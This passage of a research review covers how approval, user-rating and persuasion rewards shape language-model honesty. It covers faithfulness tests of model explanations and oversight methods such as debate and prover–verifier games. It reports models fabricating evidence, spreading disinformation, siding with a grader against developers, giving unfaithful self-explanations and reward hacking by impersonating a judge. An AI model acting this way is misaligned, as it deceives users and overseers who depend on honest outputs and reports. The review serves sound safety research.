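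Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which tactics worked, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. Giving false information, misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Logical appeals also did well. The reward did not depend on which tactic the model used, so training could favour whichever effective tactic the model found most easily.

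The juror was a language model, so these results may not apply to people. One line the prosecutors learned was "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a language model than on a person. In Hackenburg's experiments with people, false claims gave models no advantage over true ones, so people may not share the juror's susceptibility to fabricated evidence.

### Losing track of what was made up

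Wei and colleagues showed models their own fabrications to test whether they had invented evidence knowingly or failed to notice that it was invented. One fabrication came from the trial of Francis Smith for murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in 1804. The listed evidence mentioned rumours of a ghost in the area and a warning to Millwood about his white clothes. The prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, which the researchers counted as a fabrication.

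They collected such claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked each version of the model whether they were true. The later fabrications were easier to recognise, so they had become more blatant. But the later versions of the model were worse at recognising the same fabrications. Every version did worse when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked the question on its own.

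This resembles the way debaters come to believe their assigned side. It also makes it doubtful that some of the fabrications were lies, since the model may fail to identify them as false even when given the evidence. But all the claims in this test were fabrications, so a model that had simply become more likely to answer "true" to any claim would have produced the same result.

### Attempts to keep persuasion honest

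Wei and colleagues trained prosecutor models to recognise fabrications while also training them to persuade. Although the models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The researchers counted eleven tactics as misaligned, including false information, threats and pretended authority.

Instructions and good examples reduced misaligned tactics only temporarily. A prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced misaligned ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. The researchers then trained the models on honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, which brought the total reductions to 45% and 16%. Both models soon returned to misaligned tactics once they were rewarded for persuasion, although those trained on the honest speeches remained somewhat better. In some cases, a model correctly identified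 the prohibited tactics in its written reasoning but still used them in its speech.

Changing the reward worked better. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the new reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probability of convicting at the start and end of the game, and $x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used misaligned tactic $k$ and 0 otherwise. A prosecutor that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.96 using false information and threats earns 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26, while one that raises it from 0.10 to only 0.60 by fair argument earns 0.50.

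With this penalty, misaligned tactics fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. However, training increased the change the prosecutors produced in the juror's belief by only about 27%, compared with 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one when they were trained without the penalty and with a less detailed prompt. Combining the penalty with the honest speeches worked best. It cut misaligned tactics by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, and made the larger model more persuasive than the penalty alone did.

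False and misleading claims were harder to reduce than threats and other forms of pressure. This may be partly because the formula penalises each tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor that has made up one piece of evidence can make up more without a further penalty. The same model also played the juror and identified the tactics, so a prosecutor could avoid some penalties by learning which fabrications that model tended to miss.

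### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write messages that an audience would prefer. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people with different backgrounds read two versions of each message and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience picked. In one method, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

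El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in one model's disinformation on social media. The rates before and after were both low, and the other model's disinformation fell. The table gives results for the method that included predicting the audience's thoughts.

| Problem in the messages | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of products | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% |
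| Misrepresentation of products | Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were typically small. The product description for a watch case did not mention silicone, but the trained model praised the case's soft silicone. A news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model wrote 80 in its post. The models made these errors despite instructions to stay truthful.

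Qwen's changes in the sales task are especially hard to interpret. In a test of about a thousand products, the number of its pitches that misrepresented a product rose from roughly nine to thirteen, and its pitches hardly became more popular. The social media result is stronger because disinformation nearly tripled and the posts won more often.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This is evidence that training a model to please a simulated audience can also make it more appealing to people. But only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than falsehood, such as livelier writing.

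### Siding with the grader

In these experiments, a model could earn more reward without any beliefs about who was giving it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training also leads models to act on what they believe their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

When a model's developers want the same behavior that its grader rewards, the model's behavior doesn't reveal which of the two it is following. Højmark and colleagues therefore further trained copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different points in its training, on invented documents in which the two conflicted. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while another's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a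 programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

Late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

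The researchers found a similar trend even in trivial matters such as coding style. On average across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that they had become more responsive to the grader in particular, and not just to whatever the documents said.

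These versions of o3 had not gone through safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The rewards also came mainly from success at tasks, not from human approval. But the study bears on whether a model could develop something like a motive to convince. Højmark and colleagues changed only what a model believed about its evaluator, and its behaviour changed with that belief. A model with the same disposition would have reason to give a persuasive explanation if it believed its evaluator wanted one. The experiment tested promises and coding style, so it doesn't show whether explanations would change in the same way.

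### Three kinds of reward

Training a language model on raters' verdicts, users' ratings or success at persuasion rewards it for how its answers affect their audience. These rewards differ in how much they can depend on whether an answer is true.

| Source of reward | What earns it | What can penalise a falsehood | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdicts | Seeming correct or better | A check by the rater, if there is time and material for one | More convincing errors when the evaluator lacked the story, and better accuracy when it had the story |
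| Users' ratings | Pleasing the user now | The user's own knowledge, but rarely the later consequences | Flattery and false reports, sometimes aimed only at susceptible users |
| Persuasion | Changing a belief or winning a choice | Only a listener who notices and resists | Many more fabrications in the trial game, and small, uneven increases in the contests for an audience |

Raters who can check an answer reward a model for getting it right. Users do so only when they can tell that something is wrong, and even then they may not mind. Training a model to persuade rewards accuracy only when accuracy makes the answer more persuasive.

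The effect sizes aren't directly comparable because the experiments used different models, tasks and methods. The trial game and the contests for an audience both rewarded models for winning over an audience, but the training differed. El and Zou's models learned from one pass over messages that an audience had preferred, most of which contained no falsehood. The trial game's prosecutor models went through repeated rounds of producing new speeches and being scored on them. They also made about one fabrication per game before training, so there was already plenty of fabrication for training to amplify.

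## Tests of whether models explain themselves faithfully

None of these training experiments tested whether a model's account of its own decision was faithful. Yet self-justification is the easiest social function of explanation to test in a model, because researchers can ask the same question many times, changing one detail each time, without the earlier attempts affecting the answers as they would with a person.

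Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model decided, so readers' opinions can't replace tests of faithfulness.

### Testing a reason for refusing a loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, has been in her job for two years and missed a credit-card payment last spring. The form also gives her address. The model refuses the loan and says that the missed payment is the reason. Researchers could test this in four steps:

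1. Record the decision and the reason.
2. Delete the missed payment, leave the rest of the form alone and ask again in a new conversation.
3. Compare the two decisions. If the model now approves the loan, its decision depended on the missed payment, as it said. If it refuses again, the reason looks doubtful.
4. Put the missed payment back and change something the model didn't mention, such as the address. If the model now approves the loan, its explanation left out something that mattered.

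Researchers call the altered application a counterfactual. A second refusal at step 3 doesn't prove that the reason was false, because the applicant's income might also have been too low. Removing the missed payment would then change nothing, even if it had counted against her. Models also vary their answers at random, and an edit can unintentionally make an application look odd. Researchers therefore test many cases and compare edits that should matter with edits that shouldn't.

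*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for details that changed a model's decisions but seldom appeared in its reasoning. The search covered hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications, and it found some of these details in the hiring task.

Models can also give different reasons for refusing different groups, even when their decisions barely differ. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several models on real mortgage applications that did not state the applicant's race. One model, Mistral, made almost the same decisions for areas with large minority populations as for other areas, but it gave more reasons, and different ones, for refusing applicants from the minority areas. Telling models to avoid bias didn't reliably help, and it made them more likely to give those applicants the reason "Other", which is hard to contest.

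### Hints that models don't mention

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed early on, in the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that models can give unfaithful reasons for their answers. They added hints to questions, such as "I think the answer is (A)". The hints changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning often didn't mention the hints. A user who suggests a wrong answer may therefore get back what looks like an independent argument for it.

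This test only works when a model uses the hint, and newer models do so less often. A model that ignores every hint could still misdescribe its ordinary decisions.

### How far explanations help predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the decision, along with a second patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts what the first model will say about the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is

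$$\text{Predictive gain} = \frac{\text{Accuracy with explanation} - \text{Accuracy without}}{1 - \text{Accuracy without}}$$

A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 0.35, so the explanations removed roughly a third of the errors.

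Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%.

Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Gemma 3 27B scored 35%, but a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have scored 91%.

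The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. Some predictors might have been wrong even without the explanation, so these figures may overstate how often the explanation caused the mistake.

In one example, a self-driving car can either continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Both models cited a respectable principle, but their choices depended on the victims' sex.

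In a task about predicting people's incomes, models' explanations misled more often when the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had little effect. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models misdescribed their decisions mainly to seem acceptable, since their explanations should then be especially misleading about characteristics such as race and sex. There were exceptions to this pattern. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, although it had mentioned neither. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% in a diabetes task. But these tasks differ in many ways, so the moral content may not be the cause.

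### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation might help a predictor just by listing factors that would affect any sensible model's answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
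|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, because another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the benefit, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could often guess the reasons that participants gave.

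The predictors were all language models, the decisions were all choices between two options, and the models had no obvious incentive to hide anything. The results may differ for human readers, or when an honest explanation would make the model look bad.

### Supplying the missing fact

Models can also explain why they rejected an option. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested these explanations using quiz questions, with possible answers as the candidates. Each model read a question and several short profiles, picked an answer, and said which other option it had ruled out and what was missing from that option's profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

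When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. One model had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence, adapted from another film's profile, saying the director died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its answer.

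In 25 of about 380 such tests on three models, the model switched to the rejected option when given the missing fact but not when given the unrelated sentence. The reverse happened in 7. With more answer options the counts were 32 and 15, and with three other models they were 10 and 6. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons.

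The strongest result came from adding an unrelated sentence instead of the missing fact. In the version with more options, there were 36 cases where this sentence drew models to the option they had named but not to one they hadn't mentioned, and only 9 cases of the reverse. Adding almost any text to the runner-up's profile could apparently change the decision.

In most tests, the missing fact had the same effect as the unrelated sentence. The stated reasons could still be true, since an option can lack a date and still be wrong once the date is known. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. Such findings can also change with the software used to read the models' answers. An early version recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17% of the responses that Rastogi could check. With that version, the study would have reported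 six significant results instead of four.

### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

A model may give an unfaithful explanation because it can't identify what influenced its answer, or because it can but doesn't report it. Some researchers have tried to fix these problems through training.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two models to name the word that mattered most to their answer. They found this word by blanking out each word in turn and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell:

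$$I(w) = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full text}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{text without } w)$$

A model that labels "I hate waking up early" as negative might name "hate" as the most influential word. The researchers counted such an explanation as faithful if blanking out the named word changed the model's answer.

When the models judged whether short posts were positive or negative, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 12% to 30% in the smaller model and from 14% to 26% in the larger one. These scores were close to the highest the models could have achieved, because often no single word decides the answer. In a sample of the training data, blanking out the most influential word changed the answer only 34% of the time in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one.

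The improvement carried over to other styles of explanation. Models that had learned to name influential words also became better at rewriting a text so that their own answer would change. The improvement was less consistent on new tasks. After learning to name influential words in the posts, the larger model scored 7 points higher at explaining its judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and 4 points higher at explaining how it classified news stories. Models trained in the other two styles, which involved editing the text, struggled to explain their answers on new tasks.

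Training the models on correct answers made them more accurate, but their explanations were often no more faithful than before, or were less faithful. The test may exaggerate this problem, though, because a more confident model is less likely to change its answer when one word is removed.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether something influenced a model's answer from whether the model's explanation discloses that influence. In their example, they ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. They then add the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out.

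Cheah and colleagues trained two small models to report whether an added word or phrase had changed their answer. The correlation between these reports and the actual effects rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But the same models still did poorly at mentioning the influences they had learned to detect when they explained their answers. The researchers then rewarded models for mentioning an addition if, and only if, it had changed the answer. This raised the correlation between an addition's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a new set of questions.

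Learning to disclose one kind of influence did not reliably help the models disclose another. After training on random words, one of the two models became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but the other didn't. Training on users' opinions didn't help either model disclose the influence of random words.

### Before and after approval training

Approval training could make explanations less faithful without changing the information a model has about itself, because raters see only the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested this in *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), using two tasks in which a model could break an instruction and leave that out of its explanation. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem without using a solution included in the prompt. In the other, it had to choose a male or female pronoun for someone such as a toolmaker without relying on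 stereotypes about the job.

The researchers counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer, changed it when they removed the solution or the job, and did not mention using either. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of approval training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, here chosen by a reward model. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, first for the model's most likely response and then for the majority answer from 16 attempts.

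| Task | Reward model | Single response, before and after training | Majority of 16, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Smaller | 24.8% → 25.7% | 27.2% → 34.0% |
| Maths | Larger | 24.8% → 27.2% | 27.2% → 33.9% |
| Pronouns | Smaller | 13.7% → 13.2% | 14.1% → 9.8% |
| Pronouns | Larger | 13.7% → 20.8% | 14.1% → 25.0% |

Unfaithful explanations became more common in six of the eight comparisons, though some of the increases were small. In the pronoun task, the result depended on which reward model chose the training pairs.

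The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, without training the model further. The more answers a reward model could choose from, the more often it picked one with an unfaithful explanation. Choosing among finished answers can't change the information a model has about itself, so the reward models' preferences must have caused this increase.

Mayne and colleagues found a different pattern in Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Predictive gain stayed flat or fell while the model learned from ordinary text, then generally rose in the later stages, which included DPO. This result covers only one family of models. The developers also tried to shorten the model's answers during the DPO stage, so training on preferences may not explain the whole rise.

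The two findings are compatible. Olmo was allowed to use all the information it had, so it lost nothing by explaining itself openly. In the tasks that Ferreira and colleagues used, a model would have had to admit breaking an instruction to explain itself honestly. Approval training may help models explain ordinary decisions while teaching them to leave out whatever raters would mark down.

Preference training may even improve some kinds of self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept that researchers had planted in their internal activity. One model that had learned only to continue text reported a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In an Olmo model, false reports fell to almost zero only after preference training with DPO. But weakening the models' tendency to refuse requests made them detect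 more of the planted concepts and also make more false reports. Training a model to deny having internal states may therefore stop it from reporting them accurately.

Models can also learn to describe themselves accurately without being rewarded for it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models only to make decisions, and the models came to report the preferences they had learned. During training, information about these preferences moved to earlier layers of the network. The paper suggests that this made the information available to the parts of the network that produce words. If so, some explanations may be unfaithful because the relevant information appears too late in the network to be put into words, not because training rewarded concealment.

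Other training methods could also teach models to rationalise. To produce training material, developers sometimes show a model a question with its answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads to that answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that telling the model to hide the answer reduced the number of words its reasoning shared with the answer, but made its choice of each next word depend more on the answer. A model trained on such reasoning could learn to argue backwards from a conclusion even if no rater had rewarded it for that.

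None of these studies makes all the comparisons needed to separate the effects of approval training from those of limited self-knowledge. Cheah and colleagues measured both detection and disclosure, but not before and after approval training. Ferreira and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, but they used reward models instead of human raters, and their starting model had already gone through its developer's preference training. A better experiment would start with a model that had received no approval training. It would train one copy on the approval of people who could test the model's reasons, and another on the approval of people who could only read them. It would then measure what each copy could detect about its own decisions and what it disclosed.

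### Comparison with human confabulation

People also give reasons that cannot be right, as in the experiments on choice blindness, and models can do something similar. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) let random sampling settle a model's choice and then included that choice in the conversation. The model then favoured it about 99% of the time and gave explanations that supported it, although the choice had been random. When the model was instead given both a choice and a reason in advance, it gave that reason, so it could report a reason when it had one.

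People and models may confabulate for different reasons, even though their behaviour is similar. Someone who receives the wrong photograph has already looked at both faces and chosen one, so they may partly remember the real choice. The model in the sampling experiment had no earlier choice to remember, and a faithful explanation would have had to mention chance.

People may give respectable reasons for their actions because they want to protect their reputations, as Mercier and Sperber propose, or because they are guessing at causes they can't observe. A model could pick up the same habit by imitating human writing, even though it has no reputation to protect. Testing models before any approval training would help separate the effects of imitation from those of reward. Researchers could run this test on the early copies of Olmo 3, but explanations from a model trained only to continue text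 may be hard to compare with a chatbot's answers.

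## Ways of tying the reward for explanation to truth

The agreement penalty, the penalty on dishonest persuasion and training for faithful explanations all need someone who can already tell what is true. Other proposals try to reward true answers even when the evaluator doesn't know the truth beforehand. The reward can depend on an opponent who looks for mistakes, a checker that tests the answer, or whether predictions come true.

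### An opponent for the explainer

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving evaluators a second model to point out what the explainer left out. The two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said more that was true and useful. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

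In their example, a judge asks two models where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither model predicts that another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one line of argument, but two strong opponents chose it.

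The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but can ask the debater for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about 20 halvings, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

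In general, the first debater can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here $q$ is the question, each $x$ is a statement and $H$ is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the first debater can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. A judge who hears only one adviser can settle questions whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies them. With two debaters who play perfectly and have enough turns, the same judge could settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which includes who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real models don't play perfectly.

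Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which two programs tried to convince an image classifier that a handwritten digit was a different number, each by revealing a few of its pixels. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither program could lie about a pixel, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if debaters can't falsify the evidence they reveal.

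One objection to debate is that an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) answered it with rules that let the honest debater succeed in a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent with far more computing power. A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that even the honest debater can't find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a later set of rules, prover–estimator debate, with progress on this. But these results are about idealised debaters and judges, so they don't show whether a real judge will recognise a good rebuttal.

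### Judges who hear both sides

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success of debate. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose between them. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time. The table gives the judges' accuracy.

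| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write several arguments and use the one another model rated most convincing. In debates, judges became more accurate, because the change helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one. With a single adviser and nobody to argue back, judges became less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar contrast for models trained to persuade. Judges' accuracy rose by 4 points in debates, with no such gain for lone advisers.

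However, the judges in Khan's study also had a tool that marked which quotations from the story were genuine, so the debaters were supplying evidence that judges could trust. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Some of the benefit in Khan's study probably came from debaters finding evidence rather than exposing bad arguments.

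More recent trials have used claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate but fell by 1.3% after they heard from one adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50%.

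This is encouraging, but guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for a reward. When the researchers combined the judgements of a group by weighted vote, accuracy reached 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Language models gained less than people did as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from a debate.

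### When the better debater wins

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. In their version, one model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges it. In three of the five combinations of models tested, judges were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones when given both models' responses than when given only the solver's.

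Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. In the two combinations where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic was present, and treated the disagreement as testimony to summarise. The critic's presence had apparently made them less vigilant. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a later version of the work, adds mathematics problems and puts more emphasis on how capable the judge is.

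Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt. This fits poorly with a theory in which truth emerges from a long exchange, but shorter exchanges would cost less to judge.

These experiments did not use the judges' verdicts to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics using verdicts from a weaker model. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring. In the simplest version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a reward of $1 - r$ whenever the solver received $r$.

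Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy first rose and then fell. The solver learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but preventing the later decline matters more because in real use, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

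The critic's explanations were often bad. Kenton and colleagues instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, say that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting the critic to 150 words prevented this, but could also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

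Brown-Cohen and Kenton reply that the critic's honesty doesn't matter much, since developers would discard its statements after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is correct solutions, but less reassuring if the aim is a model that explains things truthfully, because the same model is both solver and critic, and the experiment didn't test whether what it learns as critic affects its behaviour elsewhere. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so a solver could receive full reward for a right answer with flawed reasoning.

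Two smaller experiments from the same study bear on ordinary approval training. In the first, reward hacking emerged faster when the judge compared two solutions, as raters often do, than when it scored one at a time. In the second, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly, although a critic rewarded just for identifying right and wrong solutions learned to do so well.

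### Arguing machines and the argumentative theory

Debate relies on the division of labour between biased speakers that Mercier and Sperber describe. Pecher (2026) tested their theory directly in a master's thesis, *Social Reasoning in Machines*. Four language models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, criticised one another's answers and revised their own over four rounds, with no judge and no training.

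The group's scores rose and became more alike. This didn't happen when the models received irrelevant remarks instead of criticism, or when each model revised its answers alone. Groups of identical models didn't improve either. Pecher concludes that arguing helps only when the participants differ, as the argumentative theory predicts.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. Weaker models in a mixed group could improve by adopting a stronger model's answers, while identical models have no stronger one to copy. The thesis also examines ten questions by hand. By its figures, models answered correctly about 90% of the time after criticism that supported the right answer, and about 53% after criticism that supported a wrong one. But an easy question would produce both good criticism and right answers, so this doesn't establish that the criticism caused the difference.

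Some of the failures also occur in human groups. Wrong majorities sometimes talked a correct model out of its answer, and models made no progress on a question about the exact words of a film quotation, which reasoning could not settle. In a few debates, one model gradually persuaded the others that another participant was a different model from the one named in the transcript.

Carro and colleagues found something similar when several language models judged a debate together. In panels of identical judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The opposite happened in panels of different models. Developers who train and judge with copies of one model may therefore lose the disagreement that is supposed to make debate work.

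It is also unclear how well models can challenge people's views. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) argues that models make poor challengers because they have no stake in the outcome and people defer to them too readily. The paper proposes that people form their own views first, use a model to rehearse the likely objections, and then argue with each other. A model trained to debate has something like a stake, since it gets less reward when it loses, but that doesn't make people defer to it less.

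### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Debate needs a judge who can follow the argument, and prover–verifier games train a model to write solutions that are easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI showed why this training might be necessary. When they rewarded a model only for getting the right answers to school mathematics problems, its answers improved, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling which ones were right.

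Their game has a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It goes through several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
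3. The next verifier trains on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, so the old tricks become less effective.

The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that batch. A helpful prover that writes a correct solution scoring 0.8 above average earns 0.8, and it earns −0.8 for an equally convincing wrong one. But a correct solution that scores below average earns −1, which is worse still. So even this method can penalise an unconvincing truth more than a convincing falsehood. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, and training went less well.

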